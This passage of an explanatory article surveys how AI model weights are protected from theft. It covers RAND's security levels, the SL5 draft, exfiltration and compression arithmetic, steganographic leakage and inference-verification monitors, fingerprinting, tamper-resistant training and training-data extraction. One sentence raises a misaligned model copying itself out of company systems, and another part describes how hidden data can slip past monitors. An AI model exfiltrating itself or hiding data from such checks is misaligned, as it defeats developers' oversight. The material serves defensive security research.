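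A particular dangerous ability may not follow the same pattern. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A developer might also remove knowledge of dangerous biology before publishing a model. If no open-weight model ever gained the stolen model's ability, the thief's advantage would last until defenders found a way to make that ability useless.

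Defenders can also do a lot in a few months. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for organisations with access to the best closed models to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A thief who takes the weights on the day of release has those abilities immediately. Someone who had stolen Mythos in April could have searched Firefox for the same 271 flaws while Mozilla was still fixing them, and would still have had any data stolen from Firefox users long after the free models caught up.

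## How can weight theft be prevented?

To protect a model's weights, a developer has to decide which thieves it is trying to stop. Good passwords and locked doors may keep out an amateur, but an intelligence agency can bribe an engineer or tamper with servers before they reach the developer. In 2024 RAND published a framework that sorts attackers by ability and lists the protection needed against each kind. Much of the later work on weight security uses its scale, which runs from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5).

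### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies. The researchers listed 38 *attack vectors*, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, from cracking a password to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations.

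The experts then estimated how likely five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each vector against an ordinary technology company. They gave the most capable criminal groups a 60–80% chance of getting useful help through bribery, but no more than a 20% chance of getting their own candidate hired. They gave the most capable states a more than 80% chance of doing the same. These are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers.

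Eight of the 38 attack vectors seem to be out of reach for criminals but not for states. A company can therefore be well protected against criminals and still have no defence against some state attacks. Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
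| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy; background checks; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate servers; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
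| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; armed guards; eight independent layers |

A layer counts as independent if it would still hold after all the others had failed.

SL3 brings the biggest change for researchers. Anyone who can open a weights file can copy it, so at SL3 most staff can use the model only through software that returns its answers. RAND suggests letting no more than 100 people run their own code on the weights, with a cap on the output. It would let 50 people work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of the experts thought the weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

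RAND calls its security levels rough benchmarks, not a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. A few thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists, is trying to turn the top level into something a company could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of its standard, dated March 2026 and released in May.

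The draft assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and techniques well ahead of public knowledge. The likely target is a company close to automating its own AI research. At that point, the draft argues, a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the access the company can sell. A rival state might want to sabotage that research as well as steal the model, so the draft also aims to prevent tampering and disruption. It treats the model as a possible insider threat too, because a model with aims its developers didn't intend might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. The draft has no measures specifically for that threat yet, though many of its defences against states would help.

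The design puts one network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet. Inside it are *weight enclaves*, the only places where computers can read the weights. Each enclave has to fit within one facility and runs only software that the company has tested and signed, so researchers can't try out new code there interactively. Experiments that the model designs run outside the enclave, on the outer network.

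Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave, so larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. This limit is meant to hold even if intruders have defeated every other control undetected. The draft doesn't give a figure because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects.

A network with no outside connections can't serve outside customers. The draft covers training, research and use within the company, so it doesn't explain how to sell access to a model at SL5. RAND had suggested sealed devices that would store the weights and answer requests but have no way to release the weights. Similar devices already protect some of the internet's most important cryptographic keys, but RAND knew of none that could run a large AI model.

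The draft concentrates on measures that a company can't add in a hurry:

- **Buildings.** The company needs rooms built to the standards that US intelligence agencies use, with radio shielding, double-door entrances and normally no windows.
- **Chips.** AI chips should be able to keep their memory closed to the computer that hosts them. Manufacturers have to design this in years before the chips go on sale.
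- **Staff.** The company has to set up five levels of vetting. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and never alone.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Companies may not be able to do this without government help. Private background checks can't match a security clearance, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Governments and their contractors can also buy stronger encryption equipment than other companies. The think tank IFP wants the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year national effort involving the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

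Some of the gaps are technical. Nobody has a reliable way to detect malicious material that a sophisticated attacker has hidden in training data. It is also unclear whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state. If they can't, a company that trains one model across several sites might have to carry disks between them, which may be too slow to work.

### How long does it take to steal a model through a narrow connection?

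Weights are unusually large for a secret. A thief can memorise a password, and a valuable research idea may fit into a few lines of code, but the weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. Limiting the rate of outgoing data can therefore make the weights take years to steal.

If a connection lets out only one gigabyte a day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to steal a two-terabyte model. Compressing the weights to a sixteenth of their size first would cut this to 125 days. The table applies the same arithmetic to the limits that RAND gives as examples.

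| Limit on outgoing data | No compression | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a day | 5.5 years | 125 days | 20 days |
| 1% of the model's size a year (SL3, for one type of access) | 100 years | 6.3 years | 1 year |
| 5% of the model's size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 15 months | 73 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) | 3.3 years | 2.5 months | 12 days |

SL5 keeps the SL4 controls. Its limit includes anything that people carry out of the building, and several people have to approve each removal. The limit looks weaker than the SL4 one because it is a fixed amount, which is generous for a model of this size.

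RAND advised companies to set their limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is, and preferably more. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to assume an even smaller size. Companies normally want a compressed model to keep running quickly and well, but a thief can compress it further, accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

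They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount used to create it. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.6%. Random weights given the same training did no better than guessing, so the retrained model's knowledge must have survived the compression.

Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression. If the original used 16 bits per weight, the compression is closer to fourteenfold, and the theft would take 144 days instead of 125. They also suggest that larger models might shrink a hundredfold or more. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of a repaired model.

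They estimate the length of a theft, in days, like this:

*T* = *M* / (*c* × *E* × *N* × *s*)

Here *M* is the size of the model and *c* is the factor by which compression shrinks it. The thief is assumed to control *N* customer accounts. Each account receives an amount of data *E* per day, and the thief can hide stolen weights in a share *s* of that data. For a service roughly like GPT-4, Brown and colleagues estimate that compression could cut the time needed to steal the weights from months to days.

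A shorter theft also gives the defender fewer chances to notice. If the chance of detection is *p* each day, a theft that takes *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 2,000 days has about two chances in a billion of finishing unnoticed. One who needs 125 days has a 28% chance, and one who needs 20 days has an 82% chance.

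Real detection is less regular than Brown and colleagues assume. A security team might never notice a quiet theft, or might catch a conspicuous one within an hour. They also assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. RAND is less sure, because many large models consist of partly separate sections. It warns that a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

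Even so, delay can make a theft pointless. Suppose an equally capable free model appears 93 days after release, the shorter of the two lags used earlier. A thief who starts on release day and takes 125 days to steal the weights would gain no advantage, but one who takes 20 days would have the model 73 days before the free one appears.

Brown and colleagues considered three defences: making the weights harder to compress, regularly changing the system so that the weights are harder to find, and hiding a *watermark* in the weights that identifies their owner. They prefer the watermark because it is cheap and fairly hard to remove. A watermark helps an owner who has found a suspicious copy to show where it came from, but it doesn't prevent the theft and is little use against a thief who keeps the copy private.

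### Finding stolen data in a model's answers

A company that sells access to a popular model can't operate within a limit of one gigabyte a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that such companies often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether output limits could work without badly disrupting legitimate use.

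An intruder who controls a company's server could steal a model's weights by hiding pieces of them in the model's ordinary answers. Hiding data this way is called *steganography*. The answers can read naturally, so a filter that looks for strange text may miss them.

Rinberg and colleagues propose that the company recompute some of the answers on a separate, trusted server. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a random number generated from a starting value called a seed determines which one it uses. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get the same answer.

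For example, a model might give "red" a probability of 50%, "blue" 30% and "green" 20%. "Red" then covers the numbers from 0 to 0.5, "blue" from 0.5 to 0.8 and "green" from 0.8 to 1. If the seed produces 0.62, the output should be "blue". If the customer received "green", either the server has a fault or somebody has interfered with it.

The match isn't always exact, because a computer's rounding errors depend on the order in which it adds numbers. The boundary between "red" and "blue" might be 0.4999 in one run and 0.5001 in the next. If the seed produces 0.5, the checking server has to accept either word, and an intruder can encode one bit of stolen data by choosing between them.

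In the researchers' experiments, about 2% of tokens were ambiguous like this. If each allowed two choices, an intruder could hide two bits in 100 tokens. Without the check, an intruder who could choose any token from a vocabulary of 131,072 could hide 17 bits in each, or 1,700 bits in 100 tokens. In this simplified case, the check reduces the amount of data an intruder can hide by more than 99.8%.

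The researchers tested the method on four open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an intruder could hide data in less than 0.5% of the traffic. That would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

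This is a limit on how much data any intruder could hide from the check, so it applies whatever technique the intruder uses. But the 200-day figure assumes the weights are not compressed. Compressing them sixteenfold would cut the time to less than 13 days, though without the check an intruder could extract the compressed model in an hour and a half.

The false alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1% and the list of contributions gives it as 0.01%. Even at 0.01%, checking a billion tokens would produce about 100,000 false alarms. People could not review that many one by one, so software would have to combine them first.

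Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it because the trusted server already has the finished text and can process all the tokens together, typically three to ten times as fast as generating them one by one. The server can also check only a random sample of answers, provided the intruder can't tell which ones it will pick.

The guarantee also assumes that the intruder doesn't control the checking server, can't alter the logs of prompts, answers and seeds, and can't carry out a disk or send a signal through something other than the text, such as the timing of the answers. The method can't detect a model that reveals its weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted copy would produce the same answer. An intruder might also find prompts that create more ambiguous tokens than the 500 in the test.

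The check raises an alarm, but it stops data from leaving only if the company holds each answer until the answer passes. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest limiting traffic from accounts or processors that produce too many suspicious tokens.

### Protecting the weights inside the chip

*Confidential computing* aims to stop an intruder who has taken over a server from reading the weights. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the hardware, which runs approved software and releases only the model's answers. The hardware can also prove which software it is running before anyone sends it the weights.

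RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which protects weights while they are in use, was an important next step, though in 2024 the technology was still immature for AI chips. RAND wants the decryption key to stay inside the protected hardware, and the hardware to resist someone who takes it apart.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that confidential computing makes responses about 10–20% slower and that most companies run their models without it. Current products control who can read the chip's main memory but leave the weights there unencrypted, so someone with physical access might read them directly. The weights may also be exposed on any connected machine that doesn't support the protection.

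Thiergart and colleagues found similar gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor to keep their memory separate, and commercial designs aren't guaranteed to withstand physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal. Chips could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved order, but it is uncertain whether that would be practical for normal training and research.

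CloakLM is a software defence that works on existing chips. AI programs usually store weights in long, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong together. CloakLM scatters the blocks and gives the legitimate program a map of where they are. It also restricts traffic between the chip and the host computer, which leaves less spare capacity for copying. Jain and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models ran at close to normal speed in tests with CloakLM.

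Anyone who gets the map can reassemble the model, and an intruder who controls the operating system can get the map. Jain and colleagues say they want to make theft harder, not impossible. CloakLM may help against another customer of the same data centre or someone who taps the hardware. It wouldn't help much against the intruder Rinberg and colleagues consider, who already controls the server.

### Which attackers can developers stop?

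Leading developers don't publish a rating on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, a few might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. If that was right, most could stop opportunistic hackers and some could perhaps stop organised criminals, but none could count on stopping a state that made the theft a priority. Companies may have improved since.

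According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, even the best current practice falls short of Security Level 5 (SL5), and companies will probably automate AI research before reaching SL5. The institute is behind the task force and so has a reason to stress the urgency, but its assessment agrees with what RAND's experts said.

In policies published in 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised stronger security for more dangerous models. RAND found the following year that such policies listed the attackers to defend against but included no concrete plans for doing so. Security officials from both companies have since contributed to the SL5 draft. Their involvement suggests that the companies take the problem seriously, but it doesn't commit either one to building what the draft describes.

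### Would SL5 slow research down too much?

The main objection to SL5 is that a company adopting it might fall behind its rivals. AI researchers are used to sharing code and results freely and trying ideas the same day. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures at the top levels that were likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of that harm varied widely.

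Thiergart, who leads the task force with Philip Reiner, accepts much of this. She said in the 2025 talk that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". US security clearances take too long, many of the companies' engineers aren't US citizens, and few would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

She proposes adapting government methods instead of copying them. The SL5 draft applies its strictest rules inside the weight enclaves and lets researchers and models run untested code elsewhere on the isolated network, which can extend to secure offices in cities such as San Francisco. The task force also wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 later, accepting all the restrictions only once they think the danger justifies them.

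Proponents also argue that weak security could lose a company more time than it saves. Thiergart thinks that once models do most AI research, even a rival with equally good models will have a strong reason to sabotage a competitor's work. A company that lost a few weeks at that stage might never catch up.

This reply is most convincing for research that doesn't need the weights. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need them, and RAND notes that many of their usual tools give full access to the weights, which even SL3 would forbid. These researchers would have to rebuild their tools and wait for approval before running new code. Keeping SL5 as an option also requires a company to pay for shielded buildings and press chipmakers for new designs years before it knows whether it will use them.

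## Can a model be made less dangerous to lose?

Guards and slow connections may not stop every thief, and a company that publishes its weights doesn't use these protections. Some developers therefore try to change the model itself, so that anyone who gets the weights can do less harm with them. The developer has to do this before the leak, and in the earlier model of harm it lowers the daily misuse value *v* for every holder from the first day.

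### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A language model learns facts from its training text, so the most direct approach is to remove text about, say, dangerous viruses before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AISI. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the researchers built a filter with two stages:

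1. A program searched each document for words from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these words to need a second look.
2. A small neural network read the rest and judged whether each was really about a dangerous topic or only used the same vocabulary. This took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

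They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They left the data for one model unfiltered. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list had flagged, which was more than 8% of the total.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, where a model couldn't compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

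The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million tokens. When developers add safeguards after the main training, further training can usually undo them within several hundred steps.

Even 10,000 training steps isn't much. The run took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can do that can probably run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. The dataset they used, together with its test questions and some related material, cost more than $200,000 to make. They don't know how much harder it would be to assemble a truly dangerous dataset.

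A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if someone gives it that information later. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Someone with a stolen copy could supply the missing information in the same way, perhaps through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right page doesn't need the model to read it. That argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a task that involves combining dozens of papers.

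Results improved with the addition of *circuit breaking*, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic. Models with both safeguards often got the questions wrong even when the supplied text contained the answer. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could store sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model draw on it only for trusted users' requests. A thief would then have to steal both the weights and the database to get that knowledge.

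### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking ability

Moonshot tried something similar on a model about 400 times larger. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

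*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during training. Moonshot traced this to security content in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised on. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks, then asked the model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each.

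| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and the removal then lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. The removal also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this makes the protection look stronger than it is, because an attacker can choose among many flaws and needs only one attack to work. All these figures come from Moonshot's own test. Outsiders can now examine the released model, but they can't repeat the comparison without the unfiltered model.

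The filter probably worked better for biology because dangerous biology knowledge consists largely of particular facts. If a model never sees the documents that contain a fact about a virus, it can't easily infer that fact from the rest of its training data. Hacking depends more on general skill. To break into a program, a model has to read code, work out what happens when the input is unexpected, and write more code. Programmers use the same skills to find and fix bugs, so a developer who removed all the training data that teaches them would end up with a model that couldn't program.

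O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as a willingness to write abusive text, because these don't depend on a small set of documents.

The two experiments aren't a clean comparison. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. A model that never saw the material at any stage might lose more.

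Moonshot also argues that closed models that have been available for at least three months are still better at hacking, so its release doesn't give attackers a new ability. This argument leaves out the monitoring and account bans that come with a closed model. After testing the earlier K3, AISI warned that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

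### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer may want to leave the knowledge in the model and make its refusals harder to remove. Further training can overwrite refusals, and in 2024 several research groups proposed ways to prevent this. Vaccine trained models to behave well despite small disturbances in their internal calculations. RepNoise tried to turn a model's internal representation of a harmful request into random noise. TAR simulated attacks during training to prepare the model for them.

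An imaginary model with a single weight, *w*, shows the idea behind TAR. Suppose the model refuses harmful requests whenever *w* is above 0, and a short attack lowers *w* by 3. Ordinary safety training stops at *w* = 1, so the attack lowers it to −2 and the model complies. A developer who simulates the attack will keep training until *w* reaches, say, 4. The same attack then leaves *w* at 1, and the model still refuses. But an attack twice as long lowers *w* by 6, to −2, and the model complies.

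So the defence may fail if an attack runs longer than the developer prepared for. The developer also has to guess the attack's direction, because an attacker can change a real model's billions of weights in many ways.

These methods did worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their study partly because two earlier evaluations had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged unrelated abilities. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found a large gap between developers' results and outsiders'. Developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best defence in outsiders' tests lasted several hundred.

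Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with many settings for each. Five of the models had published defences. A grading program scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for detailed and convincing help. The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, since a ruined model isn't much use to an attacker.

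The worst attack on each of the 21 models produced a score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's general test score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended version. Some of that drop came from ignoring the requested answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Even harmless fine-tuning weakened the safeguards somewhat. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones.

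Some defences did help against a deliberately weakened attack. One, Booster, cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, where it can limit what they do, but it can't limit what a thief does with a stolen copy.

The best recent result for refusals comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Its method, PATCHER, also simulates attacks, but much longer ones. Long simulations are expensive, so PATCHER runs one, records how far it moved the weights, and reuses that record for many rounds of defence. If θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the change the attack made, the developer trains the model to minimise

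α × *L*(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × *L*(θ)

Here *L* measures how badly the model does at giving safe answers. The first term is *L* after the attack, the second is *L* before it, and α sets the balance between them. In the one-weight example, δ is −3, and the developer looks for a *w* that works both as it is and after 3 is subtracted.

The researchers attacked a model with 1.5 billion weights using three different sets of harmful examples. On one standard list of harmful requests, it then complied this often:

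| Examples used in the attack | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Second set | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Third set | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

The paper's headline claim is that PATCHER cuts successful attacks by 53% to 68% compared with the next best method. Those figures all come from the first set of examples, where the next best method was ordinary safety training. With the third set, PATCHER made little difference on this list, and an attacker can try several sets and keep the one that works.

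Filtering has lasted longer than any of these methods, probably because a filtered model has to be taught the material, while refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and a little more training can bring it back. But Hossain and colleagues tested only defences based on refusal, so filtering hasn't yet been tested against the same range of attacks. Earlier claims held up poorly, so the figure of 10,000 steps for filtering may also be optimistic.

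### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filters also miss some dangerous documents, and a model can learn as much from those as from any others. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method called Selective Gradient Masking, which lets a model learn from flagged documents but controls where it stores the knowledge. Before training, the developer reserves some of the weights, and flagged documents can change only those. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights, which removes most of the unwanted knowledge.

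The method tolerates labelling mistakes. In an artificial test with text in two languages, documents that the labels had missed left very little trace outside the reserved weights, presumably because those weights already handled the subject and most of the learning happened there. In a second test, the researchers removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In both tests, the method gave a better balance than data filtering between what the model lost and what it kept. It also resisted later fine-tuning better than methods that remove knowledge from a finished model. The method needs some extra computing power during training.

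A developer that publishes its weights can delete the reserved part first. This helps less against theft, because a company may want to keep the complete model for vetted biologists, and a thief could steal that version. Hacking skill would also be hard to confine to the reserved part, because much of it belongs to the general coding ability that the developer wants to keep.

### Tying the weights to a chip

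Encryption can make a copied file useless on every machine except the intended one. Confidential computing already does something like this on servers. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for AI chips in devices that customers own:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own pair of linked keys and permanently builds the private key into the chip.
2. The developer encrypts the model's weights with a random model key.
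3. For each customer, the developer encrypts the model key so that only that customer's chip can recover it.

The chip decrypts the weights on their way from memory to the processor, so anyone who copies the memory gets only the encrypted version. But every chip recovers the same model key. An attacker who extracts that key from one chip can decrypt the weights on any computer, much as one leaked AACS key decrypted every film already on sale. A new key would protect only the developer's next model.

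*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes a cheaper approach that uses quirks of the hardware instead of a stored key. A *hard lock* stops the model from running on other machines. A *soft lock* only makes it slow or inefficient there, for example by storing the weights in a number format that just two widely available platforms supported. A thief can still tolerate a slow model or buy the right hardware.

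The chip startup Taalas goes furthest by building a model's weights into the transistors of a chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that such a chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a graphics processor. The chip has no ordinary file to copy, but someone who steals it can still run the model, and the developer can't repair a flaw in the model without making a new chip.

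Locks like these protect the copies a developer sends out. But the developer also needs machines that can read and change the weights during training, and a thief who gets into those can take the weights unlocked. The locks also don't suit an open-weight model, which people are supposed to be able to run on their own computers.

### Fingerprints that identify a stolen model

An owner who can't stop a thief may still be able to show whose model it is. A *fingerprint* is a pattern in a model's answers that reveals where the model came from, so the owner can check a suspicious online service without seeing its weights. Developers often train the model to give fixed replies to a few secret prompts. If an unrelated model had an independent 1 in 100 chance of giving each reply, it would get three right about once in a million tries.

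Several such methods work well on an unaltered model. When *DNF* (2026) compared a few on a Mistral model, the secret prompts produced the expected reply 90% to 100% of the time. But people often alter a leaked model, as hobbyists did when they merged NovelAI's with others.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a method that doesn't change the model. The owner looks for prompts that the model and its descendants answer in a characteristic way. Using only the text of the answers, the method recognised this share of altered models:

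| What had happened to the model | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Compression by rounding the weights | 87.5% | 96.9% |

In most of these tests, the method never flagged an unrelated model. The exception was compressed Mistral models, for which the false alarm rate was 0.6%. That is low for checking one suspect, but at that rate a search of 100,000 unrelated models would wrongly flag about 600. The researchers also tried the method on 70 merged versions of Llama 3 from Hugging Face and concluded that it still worked when only part of the original model survived.

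Other methods are meant to hide the fingerprint from the thief. *CTCC* (2025) spreads the secret signal over several turns of a conversation. It was tested after merging and after fine-tuning on up to 52,000 examples, and the paper reports that it survived merging better than earlier methods. *iSeal* (2025) encrypts the prompts so only someone with the owner's key can trigger the reply, which also makes it harder for a stranger to claim the model. After fine-tuning, it lasted about as well as an older method.

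Most of this testing assumes a thief who changes the model for reasons other than erasing its fingerprint. *EverTracer* (2025) notes that researchers haven't systematically studied attackers who set out to erase one. Its method needs the probability the model gives each token, which the operator of a stolen model has little reason to reveal. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an attacker can interfere with the exchange of messages or the surrounding system as well as the model. For example, a thief could filter out odd-looking prompts before they reach the model.

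A fingerprint match can support a lawsuit or a takedown notice. If a developer gives each customer a copy with a different fingerprint, a match may also show whose copy leaked. That could help in a case like Miqu, where a customer's employee leaked the model. The owner could then stop supplying that customer, but could not recall the copies already downloaded. Like a watermark, a fingerprint is of little use if the thief keeps the model private.

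## Can a trained model forget what it has memorized?

Model fingerprints work because a model can keep giving a planted answer after people have trained it further or compressed it. Some ordinary training text also survives in the weights, including text that its owner never meant to publish. The owner can revoke a memorized key, but nobody can revoke a medical history, so the developer has to remove it from the model. The only dependable way to do that is to train the model again from scratch without it.

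### Why models memorize

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more likely. General patterns are enough to predict most text. For example, a model can complete "the capital of France is" without storing any particular web page. But no general pattern predicts the last six digits of a stranger's phone number, so the model can get better at predicting those digits only by storing them in its weights.

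Repetition raises the risk of memorization because each copy of a passage pushes the weights further in the same direction. Larger models also have more room to store passages. Earlier studies cited in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that memorization rises consistently with both repetition and model size. Developers therefore delete duplicates before training, but *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that models can piece a passage together from several texts that only partly overlap. An address on forty slightly different web pages could get past a filter for exact copies and still be memorized.

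The evidence about unusual text is mixed. According to *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), an early study found that the chance of recovering a passage depended on how distinctive it was, as well as how often it appeared. *Beyond the Black Box* cites a later finding that simple, predictable text is easier to memorize. The two findings may be compatible, because a random string, such as a key or identity number, is hard to store, but a tester who sees one in a model's output can be fairly sure the model didn't produce it by chance.

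### How to tell whether a model has memorized something

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, consider a text memorized if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. *Extractable memorization* is the part that users can get out by prompting. As a working definition, a passage from the training data is extractable if a user can make the model produce a long, near-exact copy without including that copy in the prompt.

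*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for memorization. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

The result can vary between attempts because models usually choose tokens partly at random. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 98% at every step. The chance that it gets all 50 tokens right is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. At 90% per step, the chance falls to about 0.5%, so a tester who tries once will probably not get the passage, but one who tries 300 times has about a 79% chance of getting it at least once. If the model had never seen the text and averaged 30% per step, the chance on a single try would be less than one in 10<sup>26</sup>.

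Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that tests that look only at the most likely continuation miss a lot of memorized text, and that a failed extraction doesn't prove the text is absent. They cite earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. A trillion tokens contain 10 billion sequences of 100 tokens, so even the low estimate would mean 10 million memorized sequences.

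Researchers can also overcount memorized text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticises studies that counted matches so short that a model could guess them, or that used prompts that gave away the answer. The paper recommends running the same test on similar text the model never saw. If the model reproduces that text just as often, the test isn't measuring memorization.

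### From GPT-2 to whole books

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text. They checked 1,800 suspicious passages against its training data and found that about 600 were exact copies. Some contained real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

OpenAI later trained ChatGPT to behave as a helpful assistant, and it seemed much less likely to recite its training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others found a way to make it stop behaving like an assistant, and they recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages for about $200. OpenAI hadn't published the training data, so the researchers counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched part of a large collection of web text.

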